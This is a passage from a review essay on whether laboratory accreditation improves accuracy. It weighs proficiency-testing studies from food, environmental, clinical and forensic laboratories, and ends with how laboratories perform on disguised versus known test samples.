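A much broader sample of food tests shows a similar split between ordinary results and gross errors. In *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test*, Thompson, Mathieson and colleagues (2009) randomly picked 50 combinations of substance and food from the 2006 reports of FAPAS, a PT scheme for food laboratories that asks participants whether their method is accredited. For each combination, they set aside the outliers, the results far from all the rest, and tested whether the remaining accredited and unaccredited results differed in typical value or spread. A few of the 50 showed a significant difference, but no more than chance could reasonably explain.

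Thompson and colleagues' finding of no effect applies only to the results left after they removed the outliers, which were about twice as common in the unaccredited group. The outliers may matter more to a food company deciding whether to trust a single report, because a wildly wrong result is more likely to change a decision than a slightly wrong one. In the College of American Pathologists' chemistry figures, by contrast, slightly less scatter could explain the whole gap.

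In two proficiency tests for mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce in food, accredited and unaccredited methods both did well, with no clear difference between them. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests* (Tangni, Huybrechts and colleagues, 2021) describes the tests, which used contaminated cornflakes in 2019 and contaminated rusk flour in 2020. In 2019, laboratories returned 25 sets of results, 76% of the methods were accredited, and 80% of participants did acceptably or well. In 2020, they returned 26 sets, 77% of the methods were accredited, and 89% of participants did acceptably or well.

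With only six unaccredited methods a year, however, the statistical tests could have detected only a very large difference. About five participants did poorly in 2019, and four of them would have had to be among the six unaccredited ones for the difference to be statistically significant. In 2020 about three did poorly, and all three would have had to be unaccredited. The 2019 scores also left out the hardest measurement, fumonisin B1, a common toxin in maize, because the results were too scattered for the organisers to set an assigned value.

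Older studies of chemical measurement mostly agree with these. Steel and Turner reviewed the literature in *Considerations on the efficacy of accreditation and laboratory performance*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and concluded that most papers had found a small positive effect or none. King and colleagues (1999) examined four PT schemes and found that accredited or certified laboratories did no better. A European measurement programme found no difference for zinc in blood serum in 1999 and no evidence in 2001 that accreditation ensured good measurement of cadmium in water. The zinc comparison is particularly useful because the organisers scored the results against a reference value.

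There is less evidence on microbes in food. *Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections* (2015) reports that laboratories missed food pathogens at similar rates in an American scheme, where few were accredited, and a European one, where most were.

### The Canadian results

The one strongly positive paper in Steel and Turner's review, by Morris and Macey (2004), compared Canadian environmental laboratories' PT scores in 1997 and 2001. The paper came from the Canadian Association for Laboratory Accreditation (CALA), which inspects and accredits laboratories and at the time also ran PT. *Do accredited laboratories perform better in proficiency testing than non-accredited laboratories?* (Ken Middlebrook, 2017) reported CALA's analysis of several more years of results. In *Everyone Benefits from Laboratory Accreditation*, CALA's president, Adams, wrote that accredited laboratories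 consistently did better and called the difference "striking", but gave no figures.

CALA's *2017 Annual Report* (2019) gives one year's figures for consecutive failures as a percentage of all test samples. The rate was 1.03% in laboratories that CALA had not accredited, 0.24% in those it had, and 0.07% in accredited laboratories that were also licensed to test drinking water in Ontario. The first group may include laboratories accredited by another body, which would tend to make the true gap between accredited and unaccredited laboratories wider than these figures show.

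CALA's rules would produce some of this gap even if accreditation improved nobody's work. CALA can suspend a laboratory's accreditation for a test after two failures in a row, and a third may lead to withdrawal. There were 21 withdrawals in 2017, when CALA accredited 208 laboratories. A laboratory that keeps failing can therefore move from the accredited group to the unaccredited one, where its later failures are counted. This affects repeated failures more than any other measure. Accreditation is still useful to customers, who can avoid the laboratories that have lost it.

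The most detailed Canadian analysis is *Improving drinking water quality through proficiency testing* (Sreya, Alam and colleagues, 2024). It examined 9,367 results from 150 laboratories that counted *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates faecal contamination, in water samples between 2016 and 2022. Laboratories accredited by CALA got satisfactory results 96.2% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the others. After adjustment for location, year and delay in testing, the odds of a satisfactory result were 1.47 times as high in accredited laboratories (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.85).

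The choice of method mattered slightly more. Laboratories that filtered the water through a membrane and counted the colonies that grew on it had 1.75 times the odds of a satisfactory result, compared with those using a quicker enzyme test.

That confidence interval is probably too narrow. Each laboratory contributed about 62 results on average, but the regression that Sreya and colleagues describe does not allow for correlation between results from the same laboratory. A correlation of only 0.05 would double the width of the interval, which would then include no difference. Like the Korean scores, these scores also measure agreement with peers rather than accuracy, because a result was satisfactory if it lay within two standard deviations of the average for laboratories using the same method. If results follow a bell curve, about 4.6% will fall outside those limits however good the laboratories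 are, and 4.6% of these results did.

Ontario made accreditation compulsory for laboratories that test drinking water after contaminated water in the town of Walkerton killed seven people and made more than 2,300 ill in May 2000. The low rate of repeated failures among the licensed laboratories therefore cannot be explained by careful laboratories volunteering for accreditation, though weak ones may have stopped testing drinking water. Neither Canadian source compares the same laboratories before and after the law, which would be a better test.

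### Why the findings are mixed

One possible reason for the null results is that many unaccredited laboratories already work to the accreditation standard. Tangni and colleagues suggested this for their mycotoxin laboratories, some of which may have been preparing to apply for accreditation, but they did not test it. Of the 12 unaccredited laboratories in the radioactivity exercise, five had a formal quality management system, four had none and three did not say. Three of the five with a system got every result right, as did three of the four without one. This is a crude check on tiny numbers, but it provides no evidence that unaccredited laboratories did well because they were imitating accredited ones.

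Unaccredited laboratories in PT may be better than unaccredited laboratories in general for another reason. Accredited laboratories have to take part, whereas many unaccredited ones pay to do so voluntarily, so the unaccredited laboratories least interested in checking their work are probably missing from these comparisons.

Accreditation also covers particular tests, so a study that classifies whole laboratories will count some unaccredited work as accredited. This would hide a real benefit, but it cannot explain most of the null results. Thompson and colleagues and Tangni and colleagues both recorded whether the method itself was accredited, and the radioactivity exercise recorded accreditation for gamma spectrometry. According to Steel and Turner, accredited laboratories in the study by King and colleagues did worse when the comparison included only tests their accreditation covered.

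Recording accreditation status by method creates a different problem, because an accredited laboratory may also run unaccredited methods with the same staff, instruments and habits. If accreditation improves the whole laboratory, both kinds of method improve, and the difference between them understates the benefit. Thompson and colleagues' comparison is therefore better suited to measuring the benefit of accrediting one more method than that of accrediting a laboratory in the first place.

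High scores explain little of why some studies found an advantage for accredited laboratories and others did not. The Canadian studies were the ones that found an advantage, even though most Canadian results were satisfactory. In the radioactivity exercise, nearly half of the accredited laboratories' precision scores were less than acceptable, so these laboratories had plenty of room to do better than the rest.

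The organisations behind the studies may have influenced which findings the studies emphasised. CALA earned about C$3.1 million of its C$3.6 million revenue in 2017 from accreditation and PT. Middlebrook, who wrote the 2017 analysis and co-wrote the *E. coli* study, was executive director of PT Canada in 2024, according to A2LA's *PT Canada* (2024). PT Canada sells the tests that accredited laboratories must take. The IAEA, which organises PT every year, also has an interest. Karfopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work there, concluded that recent results in schemes like the IAEA's should count as the basic proof of a laboratory's quality.

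These interests do not explain the whole difference, because the Canadian studies counted failures, while the studies that reported no effect mostly compared typical results or the share that were acceptable. In the *E. coli* study, unaccredited laboratories failed about 1.7 times as often as accredited ones. That is close to the results from FAPAS, where unaccredited laboratories produced outliers twice as often, and from the radioactivity exercise, where they produced unacceptable results twice as often. Both of those papers still concluded that accreditation made no difference to ordinary performance.

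## Does becoming accredited make a laboratory more accurate?

Laboratories that prepare for accreditation often raise their proficiency testing (PT) scores, sometimes by a lot. But the African laboratories with the best-documented gains also acquired new equipment, training and outside advisers at about the same time, and the researchers did not compare them with similar laboratories that did not get these things. There is good evidence that a weak laboratory can improve, but much less evidence that accreditation causes the improvement.

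### Four ways to look for an effect

Suppose a group of laboratories gets 6% of its proficiency testing results wrong before accreditation and 3% afterwards. Over the same period, similar laboratories that stay unaccredited go from 8% to 6%. A researcher who compares the two groups only at the end finds a gap of 3 percentage points. Another, who follows only the accredited group, finds an improvement of 3 points. A third, who subtracts the unaccredited group's improvement from the accredited group's, finds an effect of 1 point, because the unaccredited laboratories improved by 2 points without accreditation.

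Most of the American, Korean and Canadian studies compared groups of laboratories at a single point in time. With enough laboratories, this design can rule out chance but not confounding.

A before-and-after study compares each laboratory with its earlier self, so lasting differences between laboratories, such as hospital size, do not distort the result. Anything else that changed in the meantime still can. The study also exaggerates the benefit if laboratories join a programme after a bad year. A bad year is usually partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be better whatever the laboratory does (regression to the mean).

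Adding a comparison group deals with both problems, as long as its laboratories are similar and started from equally poor scores. The comparison still doesn't account for changes that affect only the laboratories that become accredited. A new director might buy better instruments and also apply for accreditation, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute the instruments' effect to accreditation.

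Random assignment solves this, because if a lottery decides which laboratories go first, new directors should be about equally common in both groups. But a randomised trial still measures the combined effect of everything in the programme. If the programme includes a new analyser, the trial cannot separate the effect of the analyser from that of the inspection unless the other group gets an analyser too.

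### Licensed and unlicensed laboratories in the early 1970s

Regulated and unregulated laboratories were easier to compare before federal rules covered nearly all of them. In *A Proficiency Test Assessment of Clinical Laboratory Capability in the United States*, Finkel and Miller (1973) reported a National Bureau of Standards survey of about 1,000 laboratories. Federal licensing then required proficiency testing (PT), but it applied only to laboratories that did business across state lines, between 5% and 10% of the total. The main hospital accreditor inspected laboratories but did not require PT. Most doctors' office laboratories had neither inspections nor PT.

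Every laboratory received the same samples. For chemistry, the manufacturer removed many of the natural contents of blood serum and added back weighed amounts. The organisers could therefore score results for seven of the eight substances against a known quantity instead of a peer average. Removing the natural contents also made the samples less like a patient's blood.

In chemistry and haematology, the groups' average results did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence of equal quality, because a laboratory that reads 10% high and one that reads 10% low average out to the correct result. The scatter within each group is more informative. Independent laboratories with Medicare approval but no federal licence had the least scatter in both fields, while the licensed laboratories ranked second of five groups in chemistry and third in haematology.

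In microbiology, by contrast, licensed laboratories got 7.6% wrong when identifying five common bacteria from pure cultures, compared with 16.5% for other large laboratories and 19.4% for all unlicensed laboratories together. Some participants mistook a common gut bacterium for the one that causes gonorrhoea.

Finkel and Miller concluded that the federal PT programme had considerably improved microbiology but had done relatively little for chemistry and haematology. The difference between subjects supports this conclusion better than an ordinary gap between groups would, because if the licensed laboratories had simply been better managed, they should have done better in every subject. But the licensed laboratories also handled large numbers of samples, and practice may matter more for recognising bacteria than for running an automated analyser. Comparing them with other large laboratories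 only partly addresses this objection. In chemistry, the choice of technique had a considerable effect, and automated methods usually gave much less scatter than manual ones.

Recruitment may also have made the gap look smaller than it was. Almost all the licensed laboratories agreed to take part (248 of 257), and the hospital accreditor told its laboratories they had to. The family doctors came from a list of physicians interested in research, and only half of them agreed. The least regulated group was therefore probably more accurate than most doctors' offices.

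### When the law reached doctors' offices

CLIA, the 1988 law, brought those offices under federal rules. Only 11% of the roughly 155,000 laboratories registered by 1995 had been subject to them before. From January 1994, all laboratories that routinely did any test on a prescribed list had to take part in PT. *Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples* (CDC, 1996) analysed about 1.2 million scores from 17,058 laboratories in that first year.

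Hospital and independent laboratories had satisfactory results in 97% of PT events (an event is one round for one test or speciality). The rate was 89% for doctors' offices and 94% for other newly regulated sites, such as community clinics and dialysis centres. An analysis of the same year's scores by Stull and colleagues, published in 1998, found a combined rate of 91% for the two newly regulated groups. The gap varied by test: the odds of an unsatisfactory result were six times as high in doctors' offices as in hospital and independent laboratories for haemoglobin, but only 2.4 times as high for HDL cholesterol.

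These figures do not prove that regulation works. CLIA applied to every group in 1994, so it cannot have caused the differences between them that year. The hospital and independent laboratories had been regulated for years and the doctors' offices had not, but hospitals also had specialist staff, larger instruments and long practice at PT. Inspection by a private accreditor was not the reason for the hospitals' better results either, because the analysis covered only laboratories that had chosen to have the government monitor their PT.

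To measure the law's effect, a researcher would need to compare how much the doctors' offices improved once it applied to them with how much the hospitals improved over the same years. The 1994 scores could serve only as a rough starting point, because CMS describes 1993 and 1994 as phase-in years for newly regulated laboratories and 1995 as the first year with complete data, so there is no national record of how the offices scored before the law.

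The offices' scores could later rise without their patients' results becoming more accurate. The CDC noted that some failures come from mistakes in handling PT samples or reporting the results, so an office that learned to avoid these mistakes would score better. Many doctors also gave up some or all of their own testing after CLIA, which could have raised the average if low-scoring offices were more likely to do so.

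### Two years in Ghana and Burkina Faso

In *Good Clinical Laboratory Practices Improved Proficiency Testing Performance at Clinical Trials Centers*, Ibrahim, Dosoo and colleagues (2012) followed the same four research centres over time, three in Ghana and one in Burkina Faso. The centres were running or planning malaria vaccine trials and hoped to gain accreditation. They passed 14 of 24 proficiency testing shipments (58%) in 2009 and 28 of 32 (88%) in 2010, after a quality adviser had joined them.

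The adviser's programme involved much more than paperwork. The centres consulted other users before buying new equipment, installed backup power, hired a full-time engineer and retrained staff to recognise malaria parasites under the microscope. They also visited four suppliers unannounced and found reagents in overloaded refrigerators and in storerooms without air conditioning. Accreditation requires much of this work, but the centres did it before any accreditor had approved them, so the results are evidence of what the work achieved rather than of any effect of inspection.

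One centre, Kintampo, had no 2009 results because it began testing only in 2010. The totals are consistent with eight shipments per centre per year. If that is right, and Kintampo passed all eight, the other three centres went from 14 passes out of 24 to 20 out of 24 (83%). Kintampo's addition therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

Clerical errors fell from 1.3 to 0.3 per shipment after the centres introduced a procedure in which one person copied the results onto the PT form, a second entered them on the organiser's website and a third checked them. This procedure applies only to PT results, so it does nothing for patients. Methodological errors, which include poor calibration and spoiled reagents, fell from 5.5 to 3.6 per shipment. Patients probably benefited from this decline, because these are faults in the testing itself.

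Without a comparison group, a study cannot separate the effect of accreditation from other causes of improvement. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* (Cherie, Deress and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,807 PT results from three hospitals in Ethiopia. The failure rate fell from 40.3% in 2020 to 20.6% in 2022. The researchers were not evaluating an accreditation programme, and they suggested that local staff had corrected the faults that PT revealed and that technology had improved. If an accreditation scheme had started in those hospitals in 2021, the same fall would have looked like an effect of accreditation in a before-and-after study.

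### Checklists and PT scores in Kenya

It is easier to tell whether the largest programme that prepares laboratories for accreditation raises their audit scores than whether it makes their results more accurate. By the end of 2013, 617 laboratories in 47 countries had joined the programme, Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA). Managers attend three workshops and carry out improvement projects between them, often with a mentor's help. Auditors score each laboratory on a checklist before and after the programme. A score below 55% earns no stars, and 95% earns five.

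Checklist scores rose by an average of 25 percentage points in the 302 laboratories that had finished. *Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement* estimates that the share of their tests done in a laboratory with at least one star rose from 16% to 68%. But laboratories earn stars for good records, safety, purchasing and internal audits, among other things, and can gain many of them without getting more results right. According to *The SLMTA programme*, the designers also built the course around the checklist, matching items to each of the 44 training activities so that participants would know exactly which action satisfied which item. A higher score afterwards is therefore evidence that managers learned what the course taught.

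PT scores are a more independent check, but few evaluations report them. *A comprehensive review of the SLMTA literature part 2* (Luman, Yao and Nkengasong, 2014) found 28 articles on the programme but listed PT results from only two laboratories, both in Kenya. One serves a 200-bed district hospital (Maruti, Mulianga and colleagues, 2014, *Creating a sustainable culture of quality through the SLMTA programme*), and the other is the national HIV reference laboratory (Gachuki, Sewe and colleagues, 2014, *Attaining ISO 15189 accreditation through SLMTA*).

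| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District hospital, checklist | no audit | 38% (February) | 89% (March) | 81% (February) |
| District hospital, PT | 47% | 78% | 86% | 87% |
| HIV laboratory, checklist | 45% (March) | 95% (October) | no score reported | no score reported |
| HIV laboratory, PT | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

In both laboratories, the checklist score rose by about 50 points while the PT score rose by 40. But their checklist gains were twice the programme's average, so they were not typical participants. Laboratories that improve this much are also more likely to write an article about it.

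The district hospital's checklist score fell by eight points in 2013, but its PT average did not fall. The examiner may have been stricter that year, since the national accreditation service carried out the audit, whereas SLMTA laboratories normally conduct their own at the start and end of the programme. If the decline was real, it must have involved parts of the checklist that had little bearing on PT. The laboratory also maintained its PT average despite losing four staff that year, including its manager.

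New equipment may also explain the hospital's improvement. The hospital replaced a semi-automated analyser with a fully automated one and received air conditioners from donors, and Maruti and colleagues themselves linked the better PT results to this equipment. They did not say when it arrived, but the laboratory had made its case to the hospital's managers partly with figures on ward deaths in 2011, so the analyser may have come too late to explain all of that year's rise from 47% to 78%. The programme may also have contributed to the analyser's purchase by helping to secure the money. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether a hospital that only bought the analyser would have improved as much.

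The HIV laboratory reached full marks in 2012 and gained accreditation in March 2013, so accreditation itself cannot have caused the improvement, although aiming for it may have. The laboratory spent about $36,500, including $10,000 on a backup generator and $5,000 on temperature monitoring, and two American mentors worked there for a total of eight weeks at no charge to the laboratory. As part of the programme, the laboratory also enrolled its molecular section in PT for the first time, so its later averages probably cover a different mix of tests from the 2010 figure.

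According to *Building and Rebuilding*, Haiti's national laboratory went from no stars to one after joining SLMTA in 2012, while the national PT score for rapid HIV tests fell from 98% to 95% after 2011. But the PT score came from rapid testing at institutions around the country, so it is weak evidence of the national laboratory's accuracy.

*Accelerating the spread of laboratory quality improvement efforts in Botswana* compares laboratories with and without mentors from the national standards bureau. All seven were in SLMTA. The three with mentors raised their median checklist score from 53% to 74%, while the other four went from 49% to 57%, so the mentored group gained 13 percentage points more. With so few laboratories, this is weak evidence that mentoring raises checklist scores, and it doesn't show whether test results became more accurate.

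Kenya could have run a much better study. It enrolled about a dozen laboratories in April 2010 and nine more in February 2011, so the second group started ten months after the first. If the health ministry had randomly chosen which laboratories started first and collected PT results from all of them, it would have had a small randomised trial for little more than the cost of the programme. About twenty laboratories would be too few to detect a modest benefit, but probably enough to detect gains as large as those the two Kenyan laboratories reported.

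### What inspectors write down

Another approach is to ask whether the faults that inspectors record could make results wrong. *Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections* did this for one public health laboratory in the United Kingdom. Between 2000 and 2013, its staff carried out 333 internal audits against the accreditation standard and recorded 188 breaches. Two experienced scientists from outside the laboratory used the records to judge whether each breach could have led to an invalid result or poor service.

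Of the 188 breaches, 170 were judged unlikely to have any effect, 17 to have a possible effect, and one to have a likely effect. Typical breaches involved out-of-date versions of written procedures, missing suppliers' certificates and incomplete training records. Breaches for missing equipment labels were almost twice as common as those for defective equipment. The outside accreditor's inspectors recorded 58 breaches in a sample of four annual visits, and the proportion that mattered was broadly similar.

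The one serious fault involved a machine that counts bacterial colonies. Staff were using it wrongly in certain circumstances, and five PT samples fell outside the acceptable limits over ten months. Internal and external auditors had both looked at the problem area, but the PT results revealed the error. It affected only the PT plates, because these were overgrown with bacteria more often than routine plates were.

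The paper compares inspection to a poor medical screening test, one that raises many false alarms and misses real disease. The records support the claim about false alarms. Even if all 17 "possible" breaches were real threats to accuracy, fewer than one in ten findings would have been worth raising for the sake of accuracy. The records can't settle whether inspection also misses many serious faults, because the colony counter is one known example and nobody knows how many others there were.

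An effective accreditation system might also find few serious faults. A laboratory that expects an inspector will try to correct its worst problems beforehand, and those problems will never appear in an audit record. The timing of the findings gives this argument some support, since most of the breaches that could have affected results came in the first two years, when staff were new to accreditation. They involved matters such as staffing and the preparation of the material used to grow bacteria. Inspection may therefore have been useful at first and mostly a formality later, but the laboratory may also have been improving for other reasons.

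The evidence also calls for caution because it comes from a single laboratory and relies on opinions about which breaches mattered, not measurements of error. The paper is openly hostile to accreditation, which it calls "homeopathy for laboratories". It estimates that accreditation raised the laboratory's costs by about a third, but acknowledges that the accounts did not list accreditation costs separately. Still, the paper is reasonable in its central complaint that accreditation should meet the same standard as an equally expensive drug, which a health service would not adopt without trials.

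### The accreditors' case

Accreditors can answer that inspection has value beyond the faults it records. Australia's accreditation body, the National Association of Testing Authorities (NATA), makes its case largely in terms of trust and money. It commissioned researchers at the University of Technology Sydney to estimate what its accreditation is worth, and its summary of their findings, *Confidence Australia Can Count On* (2026), gives an estimate of between A$488 million and A$712 million a year.

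The researchers surveyed 165 organisations and 181 of NATA's technical assessors, held interviews and built an economic model. The largest parts of the total are the higher prices accredited organisations can charge and the markets accreditation opens to them. Most of the rest comes from savings in time and cost and from innovation revenue. The summary includes no PT scores or error rates. According to the summary, the total excludes benefits that are harder to measure, including quality assurance and lower risk.

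The higher prices charged for accredited work are poor evidence that it is more accurate. Many calibration and testing organisations told researchers that they could charge over 12% more for accredited work, but a customer may pay extra because the law requires an accredited test or because a foreign buyer won't accept any other kind. Even a customer who pays extra for accuracy may be wrong to believe that accreditation provides it.

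The opinions in the survey are more relevant but less independent. Among the assessors, who are volunteers that carry out NATA's inspections, 76% rated the reduction of risk as a significant or exceptional benefit. Their view is worth hearing because they have seen many laboratories from the inside, but they are also judging their own work.

NATA's *UTS Report Highlights Accreditation’s Critical Role in Healthcare* (2026) says more specifically that NSW Health Pathology, which runs the public laboratories in New South Wales, shares inspectors' findings across its sites and reports them to senior managers. Finding a fault in one laboratory could therefore prevent an error in another. The meta-audit could not have detected this benefit, because it examined only the laboratory where the fault had already occurred. But NATA gives no figures for errors before and after such findings were shared.

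Australia probably has the records needed to check directly whether accreditation makes laboratories more accurate. NATA accredits laboratories, and the pathologists' college runs a PT service that supplies laboratories across the country. Researchers could match accreditation dates to PT scores to see whether laboratories improved as they gained accreditation for a new test, using laboratories already accredited for that test as a comparison group.

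## Do laboratories do better on samples they know are tests?

Laboratories usually do better when they know a sample is a test. In the clearest study, they got 4.5% of blood lead results wrong on labelled test samples and 17.7% wrong on the same blood disguised as patients' samples. Studies of lead in household dust and drugs in urine also suggest this. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from extra care with test samples and how much from mishaps that can only happen to disguised samples.

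### Sending the same sample twice

A paired study compares how accurately a laboratory measures the same blood when it knows the sample is a test and when it doesn't. The organiser divides a pool of blood into portions and posts one to the laboratory as an ordinary PT sample. A cooperating clinic submits another under an invented patient's name, using its usual tube and request form. The clinic forwards the laboratory's result to the organiser, who scores both results against the same assigned value.

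Because the same laboratory produces both results, its size and budget cannot explain a difference between them. The material cannot easily explain it either, because processed blood that reads high on the laboratory's instrument should read high both times. The remaining explanations are how staff treat the sample and what happens to it on its way in and out of the laboratory.

A disguised sample has to look real to staff who handle real samples all day. This is harder to achieve with some materials than others, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found when it tried disguised samples on laboratories that measure lead. PT organisers grind paint to a fine powder, while inspectors send chips with bits of the wall attached. A PT soil sample weighs one gram, but inspectors usually send five to ten grams, so EPA left soil out. If staff recognise a disguised sample and take extra care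 with it, the study will understate how much better laboratories do on samples they know are tests.

### Blood lead

The 4.5% and 17.7% figures come from *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001), in which Parsons, Reilly and colleagues sent blood to up to 42 certified laboratories, both openly as test samples and in disguise. The blood came from up to 72 pools prepared by public laboratories in New York and Wisconsin. The researchers scored every result by the federal limits, which allowed an error of 4 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) or 10%, whichever was greater.

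In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on open and disguised samples. Seven laboratories passed on the open samples but fell below the federal pass mark of 80% on the disguised ones. Two of the seven had discrepancies large enough to call for further investigation. These two cannot account for the whole gap of 13 percentage points, because even if they had been wrong on every disguised sample, they would have added at most about nine points, assuming that each laboratory supplied a similar number of results.

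Parsons and colleagues thought that about 60% of laboratories made special efforts on open samples, but that most of the differences were clinically insignificant and unlikely to affect a laboratory's overall PT record.

The claim about PT records is true of the 22 laboratories as a whole, since disguising the samples did not turn a pass into a fail for 15 of them. It is doubtful for the 13 with a significant difference, because seven of those would have failed. The American pass rule also makes it hard to get a poor record, because a laboratory has to miss at least two of five samples in two rounds out of three. If misses are independent, a laboratory that misses 4.5% of its samples will get a poor record about one year in a thousand, and one that misses 17.7% about one year in eight. Most laboratories at the higher rate would therefore pass in any given year, but only because the rule is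 lenient.

The claim about clinical significance is harder to accept for results outside the limits. At the time, the CDC's level of concern for children was 10 µg/dL. For a child at that level, a result counted as unacceptable only if it was below 6 or above 14, and an error that large could change whether a doctor acted. The claim is more plausible for laboratories whose disguised results were slightly more scattered but still within the limits. The error rate among real children may have been lower than 17.7% if the pools contained more lead than most children's blood.

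### Lead in dust and paint

EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a similar study of laboratories that EPA recognized. To gain recognition, a laboratory had to pass an inspection by an accreditation body and do well in open PT. Twelve of the laboratories' customers, mostly home lead inspectors, agreed to slip disguised samples into their next batches of real ones. They did this in three rounds, starting within about a month of an open round that used the same materials.

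All 31 open results were acceptable, but 29 of about 257 disguised results (11%) fell outside the same limits. If the true failure rate were 11% and the results were independent, the chance of all 31 being acceptable would be only about 2%. But a few laboratories produced most of the failures, so the results were not independent. If each laboratory's results all passed or all failed together, the chance would be closer to one in four.

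The scatter of the results is better evidence. The table gives the standard deviations after EPA removed the outliers from the disguised rounds.

| Material | Open round | Disguised, round 1 | Disguised, round 2 | Disguised, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust wipes, less lead (µg) | 10.1 | 20.1 | 21.8 | 24.5 |
| Dust wipes, more lead (µg) | 19.8 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| Paint (% lead by weight) | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.039 |

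Results for disguised dust samples varied about twice as much as results for dust samples the laboratories knew were tests, but their average was still close to the correct value. Paint results showed no consistent difference between disguised and known samples. Laboratories may have recognised the powdered paint as a test, or paint may be easier to measure consistently. Recognition cannot fully explain the paint results, because three laboratories still produced 11 unacceptable ones.

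The outliers that EPA removed would have mattered most to customers. In the first round, the results for one set of disguised wipes averaged about 2% of the lead they contained. At that rate, a laboratory would report a wipe holding 129 micrograms as holding about 3. The federal action level was then 100 micrograms per square foot, so an inspector who had taken that wipe from one square foot of floor would have told the family that a contaminated floor was clean. EPA later traced some of the outliers to laboratories reporting invalid amounts, but the customers had received those amounts as genuine results.

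### Drugs in urine

LaMotte and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons in 1977, when they sent urine drug testing laboratories one set of samples openly and another disguised as routine work. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), the laboratories missed more drugs in the disguised samples and also more often reported drugs that were absent. Cautious reporting alone does not easily explain both kinds of error, because a laboratory that demands stronger evidence before reporting a drug should miss more drugs but report fewer that are absent.

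*Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes three kinds of survey that the CDC then used. For laboratories that had done badly in mailed PT, the CDC either sent experts with carefully checked samples or mailed such samples and gave advice by telephone. Both methods could be very effective at finding the source of an error. For the third kind, it sent disguised samples through the normal route for patients' samples. Boone and colleagues concluded from these surveys that a good score in mailed PT does not necessarily mean good routine work. The first two methods would therefore have missed some laboratories that needed help, because the CDC used mailed PT scores to choose which laboratories to include.

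In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported a CDC study of 13 laboratories that served 262 methadone clinics. The clinics submitted prepared urine as if it came from their patients. On samples that contained the drug being tested for, the laboratories' error rates ranged from 0% to 100% for cocaine, 11% to 94% for barbiturates, and 19% to 100% for amphetamines. One laboratory reported amphetamines in 37% of the samples that contained none, a mistake that could make a patient appear to have relapsed.

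Open programmes reported much higher accuracy at about the same time. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), one programme usually found accuracy of 90% to 95% among its roughly 350 participants, and another had just found 94.9% among 465. The difference between these figures and the CDC's does not measure the effect of disguising the samples, because the laboratories and samples were different. The open programmes were also voluntary, and only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had joined one.

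*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) came closer to a fair comparison. The researchers sent open and disguised urine samples to 50 commercial laboratories, some with drugs added at levels typical of casual use and some without. The laboratories again seemed to miss more drugs in the disguised samples. But the researchers had serious difficulty running the blind tests and comparing them with the open ones, and they called the misses "apparent". A laboratory could appear to miss a drug, for example, when it had correctly followed a customer's order that left out that drug or set a higher threshold for reporting it.

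### What could cause the gap?

The simplest explanation is that staff take more care with test samples. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments before running the test samples. Recalibration would remove a bias on the day of the test, but the bias could return before the next patient's sample arrived.

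Some laboratories also measure a test sample several times and report the average. Averaging four independent measurements halves the scatter, which is about the difference EPA found for dust. But EPA's figures suggest that averaging was not the main cause. EPA averaged each laboratory's disguised results within a round, usually two to six wipes of each kind, and these averages were still about twice as scattered as the single open results. Most of the error must therefore have affected a laboratory's whole batch, as a poor calibration would. Each round had at most ten laboratories, so chance might explain this pattern.

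A laboratory may also give test samples to its best analyst. The American rule that the usual staff must run test samples does not prevent this, because a manager can still choose which of the usual staff runs them. An investigator could check by comparing the names on the proficiency testing forms with those on the routine worklists. The studies do not separate this effect from the others.

Clerical and transport errors, by contrast, need not involve favouritism. A disguised sample passes through a clinic, a courier and a reception desk, and its result returns by the same route, so someone can break the tube or enter the result under the wrong name. Open samples largely avoid these risks, but staff must copy their results onto a special form and can make mistakes in doing so. Such mistakes were common at the African research centres that Ibrahim and colleagues followed before the centres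 introduced extra checks. Clerical errors could therefore widen or narrow the gap.

The organiser may also cause errors by transferring a sample to a new container. This is a particular worry for lead, because a trace of dust in the tube can raise the result. EPA's plan included checking customers' containers for contamination, and the results for its disguised dust samples were not too high on average. Contamination therefore probably does not explain the scatter in those results.

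A researcher could isolate the effect of knowing that a sample is a test by sending two identical samples through the same clinic and marking one as a test when it reached the analyst. Both would have passed through the same courier and reception desk. The researcher could then check the instrument's records to see whether the analyst had measured the marked sample more often.

Nearly all comparisons between accredited and unaccredited laboratories used open samples, so extra care with known tests could distort them. In the College of American Pathologists' chemistry figures for 1994, accredited laboratories did only one percentage point better, while disguising the samples changed the failure rate in Parsons and colleagues' study by 13 points. Accredited laboratories' whole advantage could therefore come from taking slightly more extra care with test samples than the others did, though if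 they took slightly less, the comparison would understate how much better their routine work was.

### Houston's disguised cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, has run the best-documented programme of blind testing. It is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 and began testing itself with samples disguised as real cases in 2015. A quality division, separate from the analysts, invents each case. Hundl and colleagues, who worked at or with the laboratory, report that the division takes names from a fake-name website, addresses from online maps and case numbers from the police records system.

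The test evidence must also look like evidence from real cases. For drink-driving cases, the division buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the vendor's labels and packs the tubes in the kits that police officers use. For drug cases, it uses seized drugs that the police were about to destroy. Staff volunteers put their own fingerprints into a local police database under aliases and leave prints on tools and drinks cans. Police officers let the division submit requests in their names, and it tells each officer afterwards, in case an analyst calls with a question.

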